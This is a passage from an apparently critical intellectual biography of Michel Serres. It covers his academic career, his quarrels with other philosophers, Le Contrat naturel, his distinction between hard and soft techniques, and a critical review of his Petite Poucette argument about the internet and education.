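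Mercier thinks Canguilhem and Serres also disagreed about what philosophy was for. Canguilhem held that only science gives knowledge, and that philosophers should concern themselves with how different values fit together. Serres wanted philosophy to describe the world again. This explains why the quarrel went so deep, although Canguilhem forgave Foucault for equally sweeping ambitions. Foucault kept to the historian's point of view, while Serres wanted to be ahead of the sciences. The letter probably followed from all of this, with Canguilhem feeling most entitled to be angry about Bachelard.

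### Vincennes, Paris and America

Serres left Clermont-Ferrand for Vincennes, the experimental university that the government set up outside Paris after May 1968. Foucault was there too. Serres told Latour that he and Foucault had been colleagues there for several years, but Serres moved to the University of Paris I in 1969, so he must have been counting Clermont-Ferrand as well. He and Foucault fell out at Vincennes over what Serres called the ethics of teaching, and gradually lost touch.

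Serres's chair at Paris I, one of the successors to the old Sorbonne, was in the history of science and belonged to the history department. He described it to Latour as a tragedy or a punishment, and said he had been "expelled forever from teaching philosophy". He had no philosophy students to train and few colleagues who shared his interests. He said he found real collaborators only with *Éléments d'histoire des sciences*, a collective history he published in 1989 with a group of younger scholars, including Latour. He also admitted that he had never been a good historian.

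Serres lectured on Saturday mornings to packed halls, and liked to begin by telling his listeners that what they were about to hear would change their lives. Poirot-Delpech, who attended incognito, remembered a student asking a question full of jargon. Serres replied, in thick slang, that he couldn't understand a word of it.

He owed his American career to René Girard, a French-born critic and anthropologist who argued that communities end their internal violence by uniting against a scapegoat. The obituary *Michel Serres, 1930–2019* dates his first invitation, to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, to 1971. Droit dates the visits to the late 1960s. In about 1991 Serres himself claimed to have taught in America for twenty-five years, which would mean he began while at Clermont-Ferrand, but he was probably rounding up. Serres had a similar theory of communication, in which two speakers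 understand each other by expelling the noise, much as Girard's crowd makes peace by expelling a victim. He worked it out before he knew Girard, so he did not borrow it, but his books of the 1980s on violence and the founding of Rome draw heavily on Girard.

Serres followed Girard to California and in 1984 became a professor at Stanford, where he taught for nearly thirty years. Droit says Serres regretted that his American reputation never spread beyond French departments, and adds that his indifference to English-language philosophy did not help.

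### Was he an outcast?

Latour began the interviews by telling Serres that other philosophers hardly read him, and Serres only asked whether Latour thought so. Serres later described his exclusion and solitude. Latour was sceptical and said that every great French intellectual claimed to be persecuted, including Pierre Bourdieu, who had a chair at the Collège de France and advised ministers. Serres conceded that Latour might be right and blamed the resentments of an underpaid profession.

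Droit says Serres was wrong to see himself as the great outcast of French philosophy, but confirms that the Collège de France never elected him and that this hurt him. The record partly supports both men. The philosophers did keep Serres out of their departments, and Canguilhem's hostility can't have helped, though only his coolness in 1968 came early enough to affect the appointment of 1969. But Serres was not a real outcast. He edited Auguste Comte's lectures on philosophy for a scholarly publisher in 1975, and from 1981 he directed the *Corpus*, a series that put neglected works of French philosophy back into print and had reached about sixty volumes ten years later.

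Some of the distance was his own doing. He thought discussion never produced an idea, and that the same camps had been fighting over chance and determinism since the seventeenth century. He stopped citing his contemporaries and told Latour that a book gets better the fewer proper names it contains. Because he neither cited nor answered other philosophers, they had little reason to cite or answer him. But the bad appointment came first, and it probably hardened a preference for solitude that he already had.

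### Analogy and proof

The most serious criticism of Serres is that he offers analogies where he should offer proofs. Canguilhem made this criticism in 1968, and Jalon later made a similar point about the human sciences. The best-known version is in *Fashionable Nonsense*, the English edition of *Impostures intellectuelles* (1997), a book by the physicists Sokal and Bricmont about French thinkers' misuse of science. It discusses Serres for about two pages, in connection with Kurt Gödel, rather than in a chapter of his own.

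Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, provided a mechanical rule can list them, leaves some statement that it can neither prove nor refute. The writer Régis Debray concluded that no society can be founded on itself alone and that each needs something outside it, which he called religious. Serres was delighted. In his contribution to the collective history of 1989 he named this the "Gödel-Debray principle" and said that Debray had solved a problem where historians had merely copied Bergson, whose model came from Carnot. (Debray had written admiringly of Serres ten years earlier.)

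Sokal and Bricmont reply that there is no logical connection between Gödel's theorem and society. The theorem might suggest something as an analogy, but Debray would still need evidence about human beings. They are right, and the case against Serres is stronger than they say, because the comparison also fails the test he set in his thesis, where two systems share a structure only if the relations in one hold in the other. In the passages they quote, Serres does not say what in a society corresponds to an axiom, a proof or an undecidable statement. However, their two pages discuss a compliment to Debray and do not examine the Hermès books, so they do not refute those books.

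Serres's quickest defence came when Latour mentioned that people dismissed his books as poetry. He answered that the word comes from the Greek for invention, so all was well. The answer is charming, but it does not show whether his inventions are true. Poirot-Delpech defended the style by saying that Plato, Leibniz and Pascal had also written beautifully, which is true but does not address that question either.

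His work on Lucretius makes a better case. In *La Naissance de la physique* (1977) he took up the clinamen, the slight swerve that Lucretius gives to his falling atoms. Generations of readers had treated the swerve as an embarrassment or as an excuse for free will. Serres noticed how much of the poem is about flowing water, storms and whirlpools, and proposed that Lucretius was thinking about fluids, in which a small deviation can start a vortex. He told Latour that the comparison with modern physics fails if made atom by atom, and that one has to consider the whole system of turbulence. The analogy led him to a reading that others can check against the Latin text, though they may decide that he credits Lucretius with too much.

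Serres regarded footnotes as protection against critics and dropped most of them in his later books. As a result, even a sympathetic reader can seldom tell which of the comparisons in those books rest on evidence. Droit thought the rigour slackened from *Le Parasite* onwards and that anyone who remembered Serres's early work was bound to be disappointed, though Serres would have called the change freedom.

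### The eighteenth seat

The Académie française elected Serres on 29 March 1990 to the seat of Edgar Faure, who had twice been prime minister in the 1950s and was minister of education after May 1968. It received him on 31 January 1991, two weeks after an American-led coalition had begun bombing Iraq. Poirot-Delpech said the members had thought of postponing the ceremony, because it was strange to celebrate a sworn enemy of violence at such a moment. He found a precedent in Bergson, whom the Académie had received in 1918, a few months before the armistice.

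Serres (1991) began *Discours de M. Michel Serres* with the two meanings of *merci*, thanks and mercy, and said he needed both. Marshal Foch had held his seat at the Académie, followed by a second soldier, an ambassador, and Faure, who had been a prosecutor at Nuremberg. Serres did not name the second soldier, Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy regime, whose praises French children of Serres's age had to sing at school. He went on to say that people had learned from Hiroshima that the human species could die.

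The eulogy of Faure is a good example of Serres's method. Faure's enemies had called him a weathercock. Serres compared him to a fine pair of scales, which trembles because it is accurate, and then to a seismograph. The comparisons are an ingenious compliment, but they are no evidence that Faure had been right about Morocco or the economy.

Poirot-Delpech admitted in reply that he had always enjoyed the music of Serres's books but had not always followed the words. He told the Académie that philosophers had turned Serres away and that the historians, "not so stupid", had taken him in and consoled him. He guessed that Serres, who had denounced honours as carriers of death, had accepted this one to wipe out the insult. Serres had already half confirmed this when he called himself a marginal man in inhospitable institutions and wondered aloud whether he had wanted the seat so that he could speak,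 for once, from somewhere central.

He used the occasion to talk about schools. He argued that knowledge was replacing war and industry as the force that shaped history, and that a country's prosperity already depended on how much its people knew. He said the French fought over education and neglected the children. He also thought that the old and the young now taught each other. The old taught Homer and La Fontaine, which take a lifetime to understand, and the young taught the sciences, which they grasped at once. He told the Académie that his granddaughters were teaching him the latest developments in science and technology.

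## Popular books, broadcasting and the turn to digital technology, 1990–2019

In 1990 Serres was elected to the Académie and published *Le Contrat naturel*, which reached a much wider audience than the Hermès books. Over the next three decades he edited popular science, helped to found a publishing house and spoke on national radio every week. He also wrote more and more about computers and telephones.

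### A contract with nature

Philosophers such as Hobbes and Rousseau justified political authority by an imagined agreement, the social contract, in which people give up some freedom in return for peace and law. Serres objected that this contract included only human beings. As David Webb explains in the journal issue introduced by Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, Serres thought that leaving nature out had encouraged people to dominate it, to the point of destroying the conditions they depended on. He proposed a natural contract between individuals, political communities and the natural world.

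In a 2018 interview with Le Monde, Serres recalled that when the book came out, people objected that nature can't sign a contract. He replied that nobody had signed Rousseau's either. This reply is incomplete, because people could have agreed to Rousseau's contract and can keep or break its terms, while a river can do neither. A better reply is that the law already gives rights to infants and companies and lets others speak for them. Ecuador wrote rights for nature into its constitution in 2008, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Serres himself pointed to changes of this kind, saying that a lawsuit brought by the Pyrenees national park against people who misused it would no longer shock anyone, though the idea was considered mad in 1990.

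Phillips (2021), in *The Accident in Being*, finds that Serres saw science as almost the only way humanity might have a future, and thinks this may challenge ecological writers. In 2018 Serres wanted the school for senior French civil servants to teach the life and earth sciences, so that the people in charge would know what the word "climate" meant.

### Publishing and radio

Serres and the historian of science Nayla Farouki directed Dominos, a series of more than two hundred pocket introductions, and *Le Trésor* (1997), a large dictionary of the sciences. In 1998 Serres and his editor, Sophie Bancquart, founded Le Pommier, a publisher of science and philosophy for general readers that brought out most of his later books.

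He is also said to have led a government study of distance learning in the early 1990s. His interests make this plausible, but his own writing from the period is not enough to support it. In a 1997 lecture on teaching and new technology, he criticised the suppliers of distance courses but did not mention any such study.

Serres's radio programme with the journalist Michel Polacco, *Le Sens de l'info*, aired live for six minutes on Sundays on France Info. According to Watkin's *Anzac Day reflection*, the first episode was on 5 September 2004. Le Pommier published the conversations as books, and Connor's *Michel Serres, 1968 -* lists a fourth volume covering the broadcasts up to June 2010.

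In that first episode, Serres described a lunch at a university in Texas, where his host had asked him to explain why France and the United States disagreed about Iraq. He answered by listing the wars of his first thirty years and saying that he had a body of war, and so a soul of peace. By his account, the chairman wept. The six-minute format left little room for evidence. In another conversation, printed in *Petites chroniques du dimanche soir* (Serres and Polacco, 2007), Polacco asked whether Wikipedia was at some risk of manipulation. Serres called it a miracle of self-organisation and asked whether we should sometimes suspect suspicion itself. He was right that Wikipedia coped surprisingly well with vandals, though calling it a miracle leaves out the volunteers who did the work.

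### Thought without a thinker

Serres had been thinking about self-running machines for about forty years by then. In a notebook he filled between 1962 and 1965, he called man an "extraordinary god" who makes things that begin to exist by themselves and "to think without him". He named this Seventh Day philosophy, presumably after the day God rested and left the world to run by itself.

The idea came partly from mathematics. Leibniz had written of blind thought, in which a person reasons correctly by handling signs without attending to what they mean. In long division on paper, for example, the rules for carrying and subtracting give the right answer whether or not the person pictures the quantities. A machine can follow such rules too, and Serres saw the computer as thought made into an object. Roland Schaer, in the same journal issue as Webb, connects the notebook passage with Serres's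 wider attempt to describe thought without starting from a thinking subject.

The other source was Léon Brillouin, the physicist whose book had given Serres his idea of noise. Brillouin also argued that obtaining information increases entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a tiny demon who sorts fast molecules from slow ones, making one half of a box of gas hotter than the other without doing any work. That would break the law that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Brillouin replied that the demon has to see the molecules, and that the light he needs raises entropy by more than his sorting lowers it. By his account, obtaining the answer to a yes-or-no question raises entropy by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this corresponds to only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

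This is very probably the origin of the distinction between "hard" and "soft" techniques that Serres used for the rest of his life. Hard techniques, such as the engine, work with large energies, while soft ones, such as the written page, work with the tiny energies of signs. He thought historians had studied hard techniques closely but badly underrated soft ones. In 2018 he rejected the American writer Jeremy Rifkin's description of computing as a new industrial revolution, arguing that industry speeds up entropy while computing speeds up information.

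The distinction between hard and soft techniques is useful, since a law or a theorem can change a country but takes very little energy to write down. But Serres drew it too sharply in 2018. Brillouin argued that obtaining information always increases entropy, and real computers use far more energy than the minimum he calculated. The soft techniques of the internet depend on power stations, which are as hard as the heat engines Carnot studied.

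### Angels and world-objects

In *La Légende des anges* (1993), Serres replaced the single figure of Hermes with a crowd of angels. The Greek word *angelos* means messenger, and he argued that most people in rich countries now did the work of angels, carrying or translating messages. In an interview in London in January 1995, he said he wanted to make a "short circuit" between the old tradition of angels and modern jobs. *Wired* magazine had commissioned the interview but never ran it, finding it too obscure and "too French", according to the introduction to the transcript in *Art, Writing* (2007).

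In *Atlas* (1994), Serres imagined a way of thinking based on prepositions, words such as "between", "towards" and "through", which name relations rather than things. The book suited the early web, where links mattered at least as much as pages. It also continued his earlier work on Leibniz, in which he had described knowledge as a network that a reader could enter anywhere.

In *Hominescence* (2001), Serres turned to the human species. He modelled the title on "adolescence" to suggest a change that has begun but not finished. He argued that people evolve mainly outside their bodies, by handing functions over to tools, which then change much faster than bodies do. He also argued that some tools had come to act far beyond the places where people use them. An axe acts where the woodcutter stands, but what Serres called world-objects, which he had already discussed in *Le Contrat naturel*, match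 the planet in at least one dimension. Nuclear waste does so in time, because it outlasts any state that might guard it, and the internet does so in space.

The idea of world-objects has an obvious weakness, since it groups a telephone network with a bomb, and they threaten people in very different ways. It does identify a feature they share, because no single user can see or control the effects of either. Serres had worried since 1960 about instruments that were broader than their makers' thoughts, and world-objects fit that description.

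### The argument of *Petite Poucette*

Serres developed his best-known argument in lectures over many years. *Quelle sera l'organisation collégiale du XXIe siècle?* (Serres 1998), a talk he gave to a congress of Quebec's colleges in October 1997, contains an almost complete version. He gave related talks in December 2007, at the fortieth anniversary of the French computing institute Inria, and in December 2008, on the Stanford radio programme Entitled Opinions, under the title "Reflections on the Internet". According to *Retour sur le forum des 40 ans de l'INRIA*, a report on the Inria event, he won over the audience by using past revolutions to explain the present one.

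Before writing, people carried knowledge in their bodies, as memory. Writing moved some of it onto clay and parchment, print multiplied the copies, and the computer made it available almost everywhere. Serres argued that with each change people lost some of their memory, because they no longer needed it. He claimed that a medieval student could stand through a lecture and repeat it word for word eight years later.

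Serres used human evolution to argue that losing an ability can free people to develop new ones. When human ancestors stood upright, their front limbs no longer had to carry the body and became hands that could grasp. The mouth no longer had to grasp and became free to speak. In the same way, he argued, people were freed from the "crushing obligation" to remember and went on to invent experimental physics. He was answering the usual regret over such losses, which already appears in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where an Egyptian king warns that writing will make learners forgetful.

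Serres's favourite example was Montaigne, who preferred a well-formed head to a full one. Serres thought print had made this preference possible. A scholar who owned few books had to memorise them, but Montaigne had shelves full of good authors and could use his mind for judgement. To describe the computer age, Serres borrowed the legend of Saint Denis, the bishop who picked up his severed head and held it in front of him. He said that people at a screen also have their old head in front of them, with its memory and calculations, and that the empty place on their shoulders is free for invention.

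On 1 March 2011 he brought this argument to the Institut de France, which houses the Académie française. Canal Académie's *Lettre d'information Été 2019 n°2* (2019) lists Xavier Darcos, a former education minister, and the astrophysicist Pierre Léna among the other speakers. In the speech, *Petite Poucette*, Serres (2011) introduced a schoolgirl who texts with both thumbs, and said that teachers had to know her before they could teach her anything. She had never lived on a farm or known a war, she could expect to live past eighty, and her classmates came from several religions and countries. He asked what schools should pass on to her and how, and answered that knowledge had already been passed on because it was on the web.

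He also said that distance no longer organised her life. With a telephone, she lived in a topological space, defined by who is connected to whom, rather than the metric space of her grandparents, defined by the kilometres between people. An underground map similarly shows connections correctly but ignores distances. Serres, who had once planned to write his thesis on topology, was still using it at eighty.

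The book of 2012 extended the speech and became a bestseller in France. It appeared in English in 2014 as *Thumbelina*.

### Evidence

Serres supported very little of this. In the speech he said, without naming a study, that cognitive science had shown that using the web does not excite the same neurons as using a book, and that the young could handle several pieces of information at once. Even if the first claim is true, it proves little, because learning the piano also uses the brain differently from reading and does not make pianists a new kind of human being. He also said that Facebook had almost as many members as there were people in the world, when it had well under a billion users.

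Serres's historical examples also need care. Montaigne's remark about a well-formed head comes from an essay addressed to an expectant mother. He was advising her to choose a tutor with such a head, and wasn't discussing print. Serres's explanation may still be right about Montaigne's library, but the quotation does not support it. Writing alone also cannot have produced Greek geometry, as Serres came close to claiming in 1997, because Mesopotamians had been writing for more than two thousand years before the Greeks developed geometry.

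Serres also told a story about the origin of *ordinateur*, the French word for computer. In a 2013 lecture, which Rondeau transcribed in *Pourquoi dit-on « ordinateur » ?*, he said that scientists at the ENS dining tables in the 1950s had asked a medievalist for help, and that the medievalist had thought of *Deus ordinator*, the God who puts things in order. Serres admitted that he had not been at the table. The word is usually credited to Jacques Perret, a Latin scholar at the Sorbonne, who proposed it in a 1955 letter to IBM France that also mentioned God. Serres used the anecdote to show that new ideas come from mixing disciplines, and Perret's letter supports the same point.

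Serres had some defence against the charge of overclaiming. He told his Quebec audience that he might be wrong, and in 2011 he said that technology was only one of ten or twenty changes he could list. But the second remark weakens his main argument, because if births, deaths, work and cities all changed at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the web did. Christiane Frémont (2019), who worked with him for years on the *Corpus*, is more generous in *Filosofía para el tiempo presente*, crediting him with grasping early the exact scale of the changes since the 1950s. The notebooks support her claim that he recognised the changes early, but they hardly show that he knew their exact scale.

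### Schools and companies

For teachers, the trouble with the speech is that access to knowledge is not the same as learning. Serres knew this, and said in 1997 that technology would shorten many distances but never the main one, which only austere training and sustained enthusiasm could cover. In *Les mutations du cognitif*, an interview with the computer scientists Abiteboul and Dowek (2018), he said that information was not yet knowledge and that nobody had built the bridge between them. He left both points out of the speech, where they would have undermined the claim that the job was done.

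One of Serres's own examples also weakens his argument. He told Le Monde that he had typed half a line of Latin verse and immediately found that it came from the ninth book of the *Aeneid*, a search that would once have taken him weeks. He could do this because he already remembered half the line. A pupil who has learned no Virgil has nothing to type, so a well-formed head seems to need to be fairly full as well. Serres's best reply would be that pupils who can look up the rest need to memorise less than he did. That is surely true, but schools would still have plenty to do.

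Serres paid less attention to the companies that run the networks. He argued in his 2011 speech that knowledge had once been concentrated in schools and libraries but was now spread everywhere, and in 2018 he gave cryptocurrencies as another example of this change. Copies of knowledge had spread, but a handful of firms ran the search engines and social networks through which most people reached them, so control had become more concentrated in some ways. Serres had the right concept for this in *Le Parasite*, where every exchange has a third party living off it. A company that carries messages for free and sells advertising beside them closely fits that description. In the speech he attacked advertisers and television for ruining young people's attention, but he did not criticise Facebook, whose growth he took as a sign that young people wanted new bonds.

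Abiteboul and Dowek asked Serres whether people who choose their own contacts online might isolate themselves among people like them. He agreed, but said that choosing also made people freer, and that the main danger lay in rumours and false news. He did not know whether these had decided the 2016 American election. He thought every means of communication was both the best and the worst of things, and that people had to live with that. This is sound as a historical observation, but it does not help a government decide what to do about a particular company.

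### The last interviews

In *C'était mieux avant!* ("It was better before!", 2017), Serres answered the "old grumblers" who preferred the past. He had lived through it and remembered its dictators, tuberculosis and fifty million war dead. He was right about the main trends in health and poverty but careless with details. For example, he told *Le Monde* that Mao was among the rulers of his early teens, but Mao did not take power in China until 1949.

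Serres did accept that progress had drawbacks. When Nicolas Truong of Le Monde asked him whether people had grown more isolated, he said that train passengers used to face one another and talk, and that the end of this was a great loss. But he told Abiteboul and Dowek that as a young man he had never spoken to his neighbours on the métro, and that he was less alone with a telephone. Both memories may be accurate, but he seems to have chosen between them to suit the question.

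The interview with Abiteboul and Dowek is also the best dated evidence of what he thought about the abilities now associated with artificial intelligence, though he did not use the term. He said that some software solved problems that were beyond human beings, and that reasoning was therefore changing, as memory and imagination had. He expected computing to destroy many more jobs than it created and thought that work might be rare in fifty years. He said the greatest philosopher of the century would be the one who worked out how to live in a society of leisure. He told Le Monde that an algorithm was only a list of instructions, like a recipe for tarte Tatin, and that people who knew this would be less afraid. The definition is good, but it would do little to reassure people whose jobs an algorithm could do.

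### Continuity or departure

Schaer finds all of Serres's later work already present in the notebooks and traces it to the idea of structure that Serres took from algebra, which Schaer calls the active core of his thought from beginning to end. According to the obituary *Michel Serres, 1930–2019*, Serres gradually moved away from academic philosophy in style and content, and his long series of programmatic, often self-referential books on moral, cultural and political questions alienated French philosophers a little more.

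The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Schaer mostly describes where the ideas came from, while the obituary mostly describes how Serres presented them and to whom. His work also did not change suddenly when he became famous. In *Topologies*, Connor distinguishes three broad periods and places *Le Contrat naturel* in the second, with *Le Parasite* and the other books of the 1980s. Phillips, too, writes only that the later work seems to take "a generalizing turn".

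Serres's ideas about time did change, however. In the same journal issue as Schaer, Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent contrasts his early view that there are many kinds of time with the Grand Narrative of his books from the 2000s, a single story running from the Big Bang to the present. In the 1960s he had argued that mathematics produces its own time, apart from the dated history of events, but in his 1997 Quebec lecture he described science, religion, trade and teaching as all changing together when writing arrived, and again with print.
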